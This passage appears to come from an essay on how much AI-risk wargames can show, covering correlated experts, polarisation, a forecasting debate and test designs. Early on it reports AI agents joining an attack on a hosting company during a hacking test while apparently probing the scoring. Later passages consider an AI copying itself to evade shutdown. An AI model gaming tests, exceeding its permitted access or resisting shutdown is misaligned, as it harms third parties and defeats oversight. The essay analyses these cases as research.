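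A Republican president agreed to these talks, which fits less well with the facilitators' finding that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damages trust and agreements on AI. One agreement is not much evidence against a general tendency, and the facilitators also said that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways. Nobody recorded what the players would have predicted about any of this.

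Of these games, RAND's Robot Insurgency most closely resembles the events of 2026. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It was much smaller than the global attack in RAND's scenario, and the agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Still, RAND's designers had described the general danger months earlier. The players read about it in their briefing, which anyone else could also have read.

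## How much can a game show when its players share a view of AI risk?

Suppose twelve AI safety researchers play a game about advanced AI that ends with humans losing control, and all twelve say afterwards that real events could well go the same way. If they formed their views from the same papers and the same colleagues, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve people who reached that view separately.

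### Twelve players who count as fewer than two

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how much less information experts provide when their errors are correlated. Suppose n equally accurate experts each estimate the same quantity, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r. When r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when r is 1 all the experts make the same error.

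Averaging helps because some experts guess too high and others too low. If each estimate has an error variance of v, the average of n independent estimates has a variance of only v/n. With correlated errors, the experts tend to miss on the same side, and the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. To find how many independent experts would do equally well, we set this equal to v/m and solve for m:

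m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 12 players with r at 0.6, this gives 12 / 7.6, or about 1.6 independent opinions. Adding more players with equally correlated errors hardly helps. A hundred of them would count as 1.66, and no number could count as more than 1/r, or 1.67. Two equally good experts with unrelated errors would count as 2, more than the hundred. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually adds.

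A correlation of 0.6 between experts is not extreme. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Experts tend to see the same data, share the same training and discuss their views with each other, all of which is true of people who work on AI risk.

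These figures are correlations between forecasts, though, while Clemen and Winkler's r is the correlation between errors. Good forecasters also agree when they are all correct, so their errors may be less correlated than their forecasts. The 0.6 for AI players is therefore only an illustration.

A wargame also doesn't average its players' estimates. The formula applies most directly to the players' final conclusions, such as how likely a loss of control is. It matters less for a finding that something could happen, because only one player has to think of it. But twelve people with the same background will probably overlook many of the same things.

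Repeating the game helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. If the results of 43 games had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, they would count as only 1.6 independent games, and even at 0.2 they would count as fewer than five. Repetition averages out the luck of the dice and the quirks of individual players, but not the mistakes that games share because they have the same designers and player pool.

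### An ending that everyone expected

The players' expectations also affect how much we can learn from a game's ending. Suppose a reader thinks the real risk of losing control of AI is equally likely to be high or low. She then hears about a game whose players all expect the worst. Because of that expectation, the game would end in loss of control with probability 0.9 if the real risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. The probabilities differ slightly because the players know something about real AI systems, and this knowledge has some influence on their moves.

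If 200 such games were played, 100 in a world where the risk is high and 100 in a world where it is low, loss of control would end 90 of the first hundred and 80 of the second. Of the 170 games with this ending, 90 come from the high-risk world, so the probability that any one of them does is 0.53. The reader started at 0.50, so she has learned almost nothing.

The other 30 games end with humans still in control, and only 10 of them come from the high-risk world. If the reader hears about one of these games, her probability of high risk falls to 0.33. This ending changes her estimate much more, because it went against what the players expected.

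The same is true of players who think the danger is exaggerated. Suppose their games would end in a loss of control with probability 0.2 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low.

| Players | Loss of control if risk is high | Loss of control if risk is low | Probability of high risk after loss of control | Probability of high risk after the other ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
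| Sceptical | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

One loss-of-control ending from the sceptics raises the reader's probability more (to 0.67) than five in a row from the concerned players would (to 0.64), even if the five games were independent.

Surprising endings are also rare, occurring in only 15 per cent of concerned players' games in this example. A sponsor who pays for a single game will therefore probably learn very little from its ending about the size of the risk. An organiser who leaves a surprising ending out of the report as a fluke loses the most informative result.

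Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, goes further. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2009), he argues that a game can never provide evidence for something, "only against", because it follows one path through an enormous number of possible decisions. That is a little too strong, since the expected ending in the example is still weak evidence. But his practical advice follows from the same reasoning. Sponsors can already list the advantages of their own proposals, so he recommends using games to look for the weaknesses.

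### What discussion does to people who agree

Players on a team also talk to each other, and people who already lean one way on an issue often lean further after discussing it. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested it with residents of two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups, each from a single city, and recorded their opinions anonymously before and after.

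The Boulder residents became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs residents became more conservative. Their anonymous answers shifted too, so they were not just saying what their groups wanted to hear. Views within each group also became more alike.

Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an extract from a book by Sunstein and Hastie, reports that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have found group polarization. It occurs in judgements of fact as well as values. When people rate how likely something is from 0 to 8, a group whose median starts at 6 will usually move to 7 after discussion, and one that starts at 3 will usually move to 2. Experts show the effect too. US federal judges vote more ideologically when the other judges on the panel were appointed by presidents of the same party.

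Sunstein and Hastie give three reasons why discussion makes a group that already leans one way more extreme. Most of the arguments that members hear lean that way. Members also want the others to think well of them. They become more confident, and so more extreme, when they find that others agree with them. The effect is stronger in groups with a shared identity, which many people who work on AI risk have.

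If a group of AI safety researchers leaves a game more worried than before, they might have become just as worried by talking about AI for an afternoon. Comparing the game with questionnaires that each person fills in alone would not rule this out, because the questionnaires involve no discussion.

Discussion doesn't always polarise people. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) found that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they discussed immigration only with one another. The researchers conclude that norms of good discussion can reduce the harm that like-minded groups do. In the preprint *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, and discussion made their choices more moderate. A facilitator who makes each team consider reasons against its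 plan may therefore be able to limit polarisation.

Moving to a more extreme view can also bring a group closer to the truth, if it was already leaning the right way. Polarisation makes the players' growing confidence poor evidence for their view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

### Playing people you disagree with

A game about AI may need players to act as a president, a chief executive who doubts the danger and an AI with goals its makers did not intend. If all the players are worried about AI, they have to rely on their own community's picture of presidents, sceptics and AIs to play these roles.

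Downes-Martin doubts that people can do this well. He cites research showing that they cannot reliably say how they would have decided with different information, and he thinks they are even worse at predicting other people's decisions. In Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw even American players struggle to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. An AI researcher who has never worked in government will probably find it harder still to play a cabinet minister.

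Downes-Martin warns that players want to please their boss or their community, which may make this problem worse. Someone playing a sceptical executive in front of colleagues who worry about AI has little reason to make the character persuasive.

According to Downes-Martin, a poor portrayal of an opponent matters when organisers want to know what that opponent would decide, but not when they want to know how a team would cope with the most dangerous opponent possible. When an AI company tests its plan for shutting down a misbehaving system, for example, the person playing the AI only has to look for the most damaging thing it could do. If she finds a way around the shutdown, the plan has a flaw, whether or not a real AI would want to exploit it. The game would be useful to the company, but it would not be evidence that AI systems are likely to resist shutdown.

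Downes-Martin also suggests recording what each side meant by its moves and how the other side interpreted them. If American officials play the American government, their interpretation of a Chinese announcement is useful evidence of how such officials might interpret a real one, even if the player who wrote it understands little about China. That player's interpretation of American moves is much less useful. By this reasoning, an AI researcher who plays an AI company provides better evidence than one who plays a senator.

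### Experts on something that has not happened

Downes-Martin also warns about players who overrate their own expertise. He cites research by Kruger and Dunning in which the least competent quarter of people tended to rate themselves well above average. This is a particular problem in games about new ideas. The newer an idea is, the fewer people understand it, but he finds that plenty of players think they do. In a game he calls UC-04, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more novel concepts.

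A sponsor may then think she is watching experts use a new idea when she is watching beginners struggle with it. A game played by beginners can help her find out what training people need, but it is a poor guide to what would happen once somebody had learned to use the idea properly.

Games about advanced AI consist largely of new ideas. Even a player who knows today's AI systems very well has no experience of managing a superintelligence or enforcing an international pause, because nobody does. The other players may still defer to her on those subjects because she knows the most about AI.

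Downes-Martin recommends limiting a game to a few new concepts, asking players to rate their knowledge when they register, and perhaps testing that knowledge. He also recommends playing repeatedly with the same core players so that they can become experts. This suits his purpose, but it conflicts with the need for independent opinions. Players who return for ten games will understand the game much better, but they may still hold any mistaken beliefs about AI that they shared at the start.

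### What shared concern leaves open

Defenders of these games can reply that players who agree about the risk can still surprise each other. Two people who think AI has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may disagree about who should pause first, who should inspect the data centres and what to do about cheating. Their shared concern doesn't settle how the negotiations will go. In the two AI Futures games about a pause, the result seemed to depend on which government needed the deal more.

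This is a good reply, but it limits what a report can claim. A game among players who already worry about AI risk is weak evidence that the risk is high, though it may be much better evidence about how an agreement to reduce the risk could collapse, if the players know enough about the governments and companies they represent.

Defenders can also argue that the people who study AI most closely may be worried because of what they have learned, in which case excluding them would make the game worse. Clemen and Winkler's formula would not count such agreement against them, since it penalises shared errors, not shared knowledge. But a reader of the report can't tell which kind of agreement the players have. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to choose to study its risks, so the link between expertise and concern doesn't show that expertise produced the concern.

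Replacing the concerned players with sceptics would not solve the problem either, because sceptics have their own assumptions. Someone who expects AI progress to stall may play an AI company as if its research will achieve little. Her game will then probably end calmly, and in the invented example a calm ending lowers the reader's probability of high risk only from 0.50 to 0.47.

### Eight weeks of argument

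Bringing the two sides together is a more promising idea. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, though in a long debate rather than a wargame. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were experts recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

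Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. In each call, both people had to summarise the other's view, then look together for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers to this and some related questions.

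| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

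The two sides moved closer by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The debate may have had little to do with this. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so we can't tell how much the debate changed the forecasts.

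In a survey at the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so their disagreement did not seem to come from misunderstanding. This gives some reason to hope that a concerned player could state a sceptical executive's case accurately, but it would be harder to predict what that executive would do under pressure.

Expertise does not seem to fully explain the disagreement either. In the institute's earlier and larger forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, well above the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent but far below the concerned group's 25 per cent. The concerned group's figure came from a later, slightly different question, which also included a permanent collapse. The researchers had also chosen that group partly because they expected its members to give high numbers. Organisers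 who find players by word of mouth in the AI safety community may be unintentionally making a similar selection.

### What that means for mixed games

Eight weeks of supported argument moved people so little that a game lasting a few hours is unlikely to make concerned and sceptical players agree about the size of the risk. The study was small, and its participants may have changed their minds in the more than three years since. Playing a game might also change minds in a way that a debate doesn't. But given the sceptics' reasons, a game would probably have trouble persuading them.

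The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI would persuade them more. Players in a wargame imagine each step, so the game is not such a demonstration. One sceptic complained that the concerned side spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", "gaming out doom-loop scenarios". He probably didn't mean wargames in particular, but a game that ended in doom would be unlikely to change his mind.

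Even a real demonstration might do little to narrow disagreement about AI risk. One of the best tests that participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

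Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information. That is reasonable, but it makes opinions within each camp less independent, because they tend to move together.

A game also doesn't test most of what the two sides disagreed about. They had different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In a game like the one Adler played, the designers, the dice and the facilitator determine most of the answers. The players mainly decide how society responds, and either side is most likely to learn something from a game about that. Events also changed some of the concerned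 participants' minds about society's response in 2023.

A game whose players hold different views can be useful even if nobody changes their mind. In War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*, Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, compares a game's sponsor to an executive with several advisers. One biased adviser can control how the executive sees a problem, but several with different biases can leave her better informed, as long as they argue in front of her and return to the same points over time. Nagle wants the people running a game to record unresolved disagreements so that someone can investigate them later.

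Suppose the facilitator rules that the AI has copied itself onto thousands of computers. Worried players may accept this because they expected it. A sceptic will ask how it got past the companies' security and who was paying for the electricity. The facilitator may then find a good answer or change the ruling. If she can do neither, the report can at least list the escape as an assumption instead of a finding.

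A mixed group also does better under the effective-number formula. Suppose six concerned players and six sceptics are equally accurate, and their errors correlate at 0.6 within each camp and not at all between camps. Each camp then counts as 1.5 independent opinions and the whole group as 3, almost twice the figure for twelve players from one camp. If one side knows much less about the subject, the gain is smaller and could disappear.

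Sceptics can also cause practical problems in a three-hour game, which has little time for arguments about whether its premise is possible. A sceptic who keeps raising them may prevent anyone from finding out how governments would respond if the premise came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's moderators had to step in a few times when discussions became combative, but they had eight weeks in which to recover. Nagle also thinks short games make players depend more on the organisers' framing of the problem, and he recommends spreading play over a longer period.

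Putting a concerned player and a sceptic on the same team may also hide the disagreement that mixing them was meant to reveal. If the two run an AI company together, they might compromise on a short delay that neither thinks a real company would choose. It may be better to let a sceptic run a company alone, or to seat one beside the facilitator to challenge her rulings.

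## How can organisers tell whether a game added anything worth its cost?

Inviting players who disagree makes a game more likely to produce something new. To find out whether it did, organisers have to record what the players think before the game, then compare that with what they think afterwards.

Even the record of play is often missing. Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran the International Crisis Wargame, collects old games for an archive. She told the Hoover Institution that some reports from the 1960s include verbatim notes because the games had stenographers. Most files from the 1980s onwards contain only a polished summary, so readers can't trace a finding back to the move that produced it.

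### A test for the island game

Suppose the foreign ministry wants to test its island game. It recruits 36 people with similar jobs instead of 12, and draws lots to divide them into three groups of 12. One group plays the game. In the questionnaire group, each person works alone to answer the questions the game is meant to address. The Delphi group answers the same questions in several rounds with anonymous feedback. All three groups get the same briefing and amount of time.

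| Step | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Everyone writes down expectations before the briefing | The players already believed the finding |
| Everyone adds to these notes after the briefing | The finding came from the briefing papers |
| The questionnaire group answers without playing | Thinking carefully about the questions was enough |
| The Delphi group answers with feedback | Pooling what people knew was enough |
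| Judges compare findings without knowing their source | The organisers favoured their own method |
| The ministry checks the surviving findings by other means | The finding was new but false |

The notes should include reasons as well as forecasts, and someone outside the design team should keep them until the game is over. They will never be complete, because people know things they wouldn't think to write down but would mention if questioned carefully. So the ministry also needs the other two groups to estimate the asking baseline.

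The judges should pool the questionnaire group's 12 sets of answers, because 12 people will think of more than one person would. The Delphi group is a harder test for the game, because the group's members can also combine what they know. The ministry can make the test harder still by asking each side's experts how they would respond to the other side's likely moves, as the cleverer interviewer did in the ladder game.

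Before the judges see the findings, an editor rewrites them in the same style and removes giveaways such as "in round two". The judges also need a rule, agreed beforehand, for how similar two findings must be to count as the same. Otherwise they could treat "insurers matter" and "insurers could close the port before any navy does" as one finding or two, depending on which method they wanted to win. Comparing the decisions of two judges working separately would show how often the rule leaves room for disagreement.

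For the final step, the ministry might ask underwriters to read the findings about insurance, or look at what shipping companies did in past crises. It should check the other two groups' findings as well as the game's. Otherwise it would learn how often the game's findings were wrong, but not whether asking people produced wrong findings more often.

### Why 20 players can be only four observations

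Running the game several times would give a better test, but the ministry has to count games rather than players. Four games with five players each give four observations of what the game produces, not 20, because the five people in a game see the same warning shot and respond to one another's moves. If the adjudicator in one game decides that a freighter sinks, that one ruling may convince all five players that the port would close.

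The formula for correlated experts also applies here. If r is the correlation between players in the same game, 20 players in four games of five count as 20 / (1 + 4r) independent players. The result is 20 if r is 0, about 6.7 if r is 0.5, and 4 if r is 1. For the findings in a report, r is in effect 1, because each game produces one report. A Delphi group also counts as one observation, because its members read each other's answers.

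For *Game of Drones* (2019), Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which had to plan the American response after a hostile country shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that it was a drone, and three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. All three of those teams planned air strikes, while none of the drone teams attacked.

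Lin-Greenberg considers seven teams too few for statistical analysis. The split is still suggestive, because if the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams that planned air strikes would be exactly the three with a dead crew is 1 in 35. An analyst who counted the 28 people separately, four to a team, would put the chance at about 1 in 30 million, which is far too confident a conclusion to draw from seven plans.

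The ministry can use the same arithmetic to decide how many games to run. If it ran three games and three Delphi groups, and every game did better than every group, the chance of that result by luck would be 1 in 20. With four of each, it would be 1 in 70. One game and one Delphi group can show that play produced something on that occasion, but not that it usually does. Schneider says that most US Department of Defense games are run once, or once a year, so few sponsors could currently compare several games with several groups.

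### Ten findings for $200,000

Suppose the island game costs $200,000 and its report lists ten findings. The judges match six of them to notes the players wrote before the briefing. The questionnaire group finds nothing beyond these six, but the Delphi group finds two of the other four.

That leaves two findings. The first is that escorts would make insurers withdraw sooner, because underwriters would take the warships as a sign that shooting was likely. The second is that shipping companies would register their vessels in a neutral country within a week. The ministry asks several underwriters, who confirm the first finding and show how they priced a similar case. The neutral country's shipping registry says registration takes at least a month. The adjudicator had allowed it in a week because nobody in the room knew how long it took.

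| Findings counted | Number | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|
| All findings in the report | 10 | $20,000 |
| Those missing from the players' notes | 4 | $50,000 |
| Those that the Delphi group also missed | 2 | $100,000 |
| Those that survived checking | 1 | $200,000 |

The game cost $200,000 and produced one confirmed finding that asking didn't. A sponsor who divides the cost by the number of findings in the report will get $20,000 each, which understates what the new finding cost. Cost per finding is useful for comparing methods, but the value of a finding depends on the decisions it might change. If the ministry was about to spend $5 million on escorts that would have emptied the port, the finding paid for the game many times over. If nobody was going to send escorts, it was worth very little.

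The comparison also has to include what the Delphi group found and the game missed. Suppose the group cost $40,000 and produced two such findings, both later confirmed. Each cost $20,000, a tenth of the cost of each finding from the game. The ministry might then start with a Delphi exercise next time and pay for a game only if important questions remained about how the two sides would react to each other.

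The test isn't cheap either, because the ministry has to pay for 24 more people, the judges and the checks. Testing every game would make little sense, but an organisation that runs games every year could test a few and use the results to decide how much to spend on the rest.

### Benefits that the count misses

The six findings in the players' notes may have been useful. Perhaps only one player believed each of them beforehand and the game convinced the other 11, as the merger game convinced the head of FMC. The count also doesn't measure the game's value as training.

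Players often value games most for training. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, asked people who had played in crisis games at the university to rate them for 13 uses, from 0 to 6. Training diplomats and officers scored 4.3, as did teaching students. Discovering policy options that nobody had anticipated scored 4.2, but working out how other countries would react to American policies scored only 3.4. Respondents frequently complained, however, that teaching with games took too much time and money compared with ordinary methods.

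Respondents also said that playing together made it easier for people in different professions to communicate afterwards. Such contacts might matter more in a real crisis than anything in the game's report. Sponsors can measure this benefit, but they need a comparison here too. The ministry could count how many of the 12 players got in touch with each other over the following year, and do the same for similar people who had spent a day together at a conference. If a cheaper event would have led to as much contact, this benefit does not justify the game's extra cost.

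### Surveys of people who have played

Several researchers have surveyed players about what a game taught them. Most of these surveys can't separate the effect of play from everything else that happened that day.

Barringer and Whaley received answers from 82 of the 148 people who had played in nine MIT games since 1958, and 57 of them said they had learned something. But Barringer and Whaley concluded that play mostly gave people a "heightened awareness of things previously known". Critics of wargames say much the same, but this conclusion came from the centre that ran the games.

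Barringer and Whaley's own figures don't clearly support it, though. When they asked for something striking that players had learned about planning foreign policy, 33 people named something and only three said the game had emphasised what they already knew. But they surveyed players only after the games, in some cases six years later, so there is no record of what was new to the players.

They also asked 14 questions about crises from the earlier games, and people who had played the relevant game answered much like people who had played other ones. In a game about a revolt in Iran, for example, both American and Soviet forces intervened. None of the eight respondents who had played that game thought this was likely in reality, compared with 12 of the 60 others. In a game about Angola, a civil war set off conflict across much of Africa. All eight of its players thought this likely, compared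 with 34 of the 62 others. With 14 questions, however, one gap of that size could well be due to chance.

Barringer and Whaley took these results as evidence that playing through a crisis does not narrow people's thinking about similar crises. They also suggest that players didn't usually treat what happened in a game as a forecast, which should reassure anyone who shares Levine's worry that acting out a scenario makes it seem probable.

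A much larger study, *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018), did survey people beforehand. It covered 39 sessions of the game World Climate, with 2,042 participants in total. Players negotiate as countries or groups of countries and pledge to cut their emissions. A computer model then calculates how much the planet would warm, and the players negotiate again.

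After playing, 85 per cent of those analysed understood that human activity causes climate change, up from 74 per cent. The share who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33 to 50 per cent. Many players had expected its level to fall as soon as emissions fell, but it keeps rising while emissions exceed what the land and oceans absorb. But this lesson came from the computer model, so a lecturer with the same model might have taught it just as well.

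The study had no comparison group that attended a lecture or did nothing. The facilitators also gave a presentation about climate change after the first survey, which could account for some of the gains. Only 42 per cent of participants gave answers that the researchers could use. Missing answers are a bigger problem in *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), which describes a wargame about social media manipulation for Australian students. Of the 256 who completed the survey beforehand, only 83 answered the follow-up. If people who enjoyed a game are more likely to answer the second survey, the results will make the game look more effective than it was.

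World Climate hardly changed how urgent climate change felt to players who were already worried. On a scale from 0 to 1, the third who felt most urgency went from 0.88 to 0.87, while the third who felt least went from 0.59 to 0.69. Rooney-Varga and colleagues point out that people near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Some of this difference would appear even without a game, because people with unusually low scores on one survey tend to score closer to the average on the next. A survey that only asks AI safety researchers how worried they are before and after a game will probably find little change, even if they learned a lot about something else.

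Views about AI can also shift without a game. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about a book Soares co-wrote on the danger of human extinction from AI. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, views shifted, mostly among those new to the subject. An organiser who saw the same shift after a game might easily credit the game.

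### The one randomised comparison

Among these studies, only *Education from inside the bunker* (Waddington, Thomas and colleagues) assigned people at random to play a game or do something else. The students who played used Defcon, a video game about nuclear war in which players place missile silos and submarines on a world map, then try to kill more of the enemy's population than they lose of their own. Of 141 students, 68 played for 60 to 75 minutes and 73 spent 45 minutes reading news articles about nuclear weapons. Both groups gave their views on 12 statements before and after.

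The readers' answers changed significantly on ten of the statements and the players' on six. Readers' total scores, which measured how negatively they felt about nuclear weapons and war, rose by 3.8 points and players' by 2.9. Waddington and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but the test result they report would occur by chance about one time in six. It is safer to conclude that reading changed attitudes about as much as playing did, and in less time.

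Without the readers to compare against, the game would have looked successful, because players' attitudes shifted on half the statements. The researchers also reworded the statements for the second survey, which may itself have changed some answers. Both groups saw the new wording, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

However, Defcon is very different from a policy game. The students did not have to negotiate with anyone or represent a government, and the researchers measured their attitudes rather than whether they had discovered anything. The result is therefore not evidence that reading is as good as a wargame for finding out how a blockade might go.

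A study closer in subject tested officers at the US Naval War College before and after they studied the battle of Leyte Gulf, and again after some of them played a wargame about it. The results suggested that the game increased learning. But the instructors chose whether their classes would play, and those who like wargames may also teach the battle differently. The officers were also learning established material, which a teacher can test against known answers.

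None of these studies compared a multiplayer game with structured elicitation from similar people and then checked which findings were new and true. Green and Armstrong came closer with their role plays, but they scored only forecasts chosen from a list.

### Shorter games and artificial players

If a game does add something, a shorter version might add nearly as much. That seemed true for the player who compared an hour and a half of play with more than six hours of the AI Futures exercise. But this is only one anecdote, the two games were different, and a player's first game about AI may affect how much they learn from the next.

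Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped create Intelligence Rising, has had the opposite experience. The game normally takes four to five hours, and he told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but "it just doesn't work". An abbreviated version still takes about three hours. He knows the game far better than its players do, but his view is also an impression, and his game has a long technology tree to get through.

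Organisers could settle this for a particular game by randomly assigning players to the short or long version, then giving both groups the ministry's test. With 12 players, cutting the game from six hours to an hour and a half saves 54 hours of their time. The short version could produce slightly fewer findings and still be the better choice, unless the missing findings depend on the later rounds, when each side has had time to react to the other's mistakes.

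Language models could make repetition cheaper still. Organisers could give each model a fixed set of stated beliefs and run the same game hundreds of times. They could then see whether the rules lead to the same ending whatever the players believe, or whether particular combinations of beliefs produce an ending that none of the models had predicted. They could not learn from this what human players would discover or how real officials would behave, partly because, as an article in War on the Rocks warns, models have their own biases and their answers depend on the wording of the prompt.
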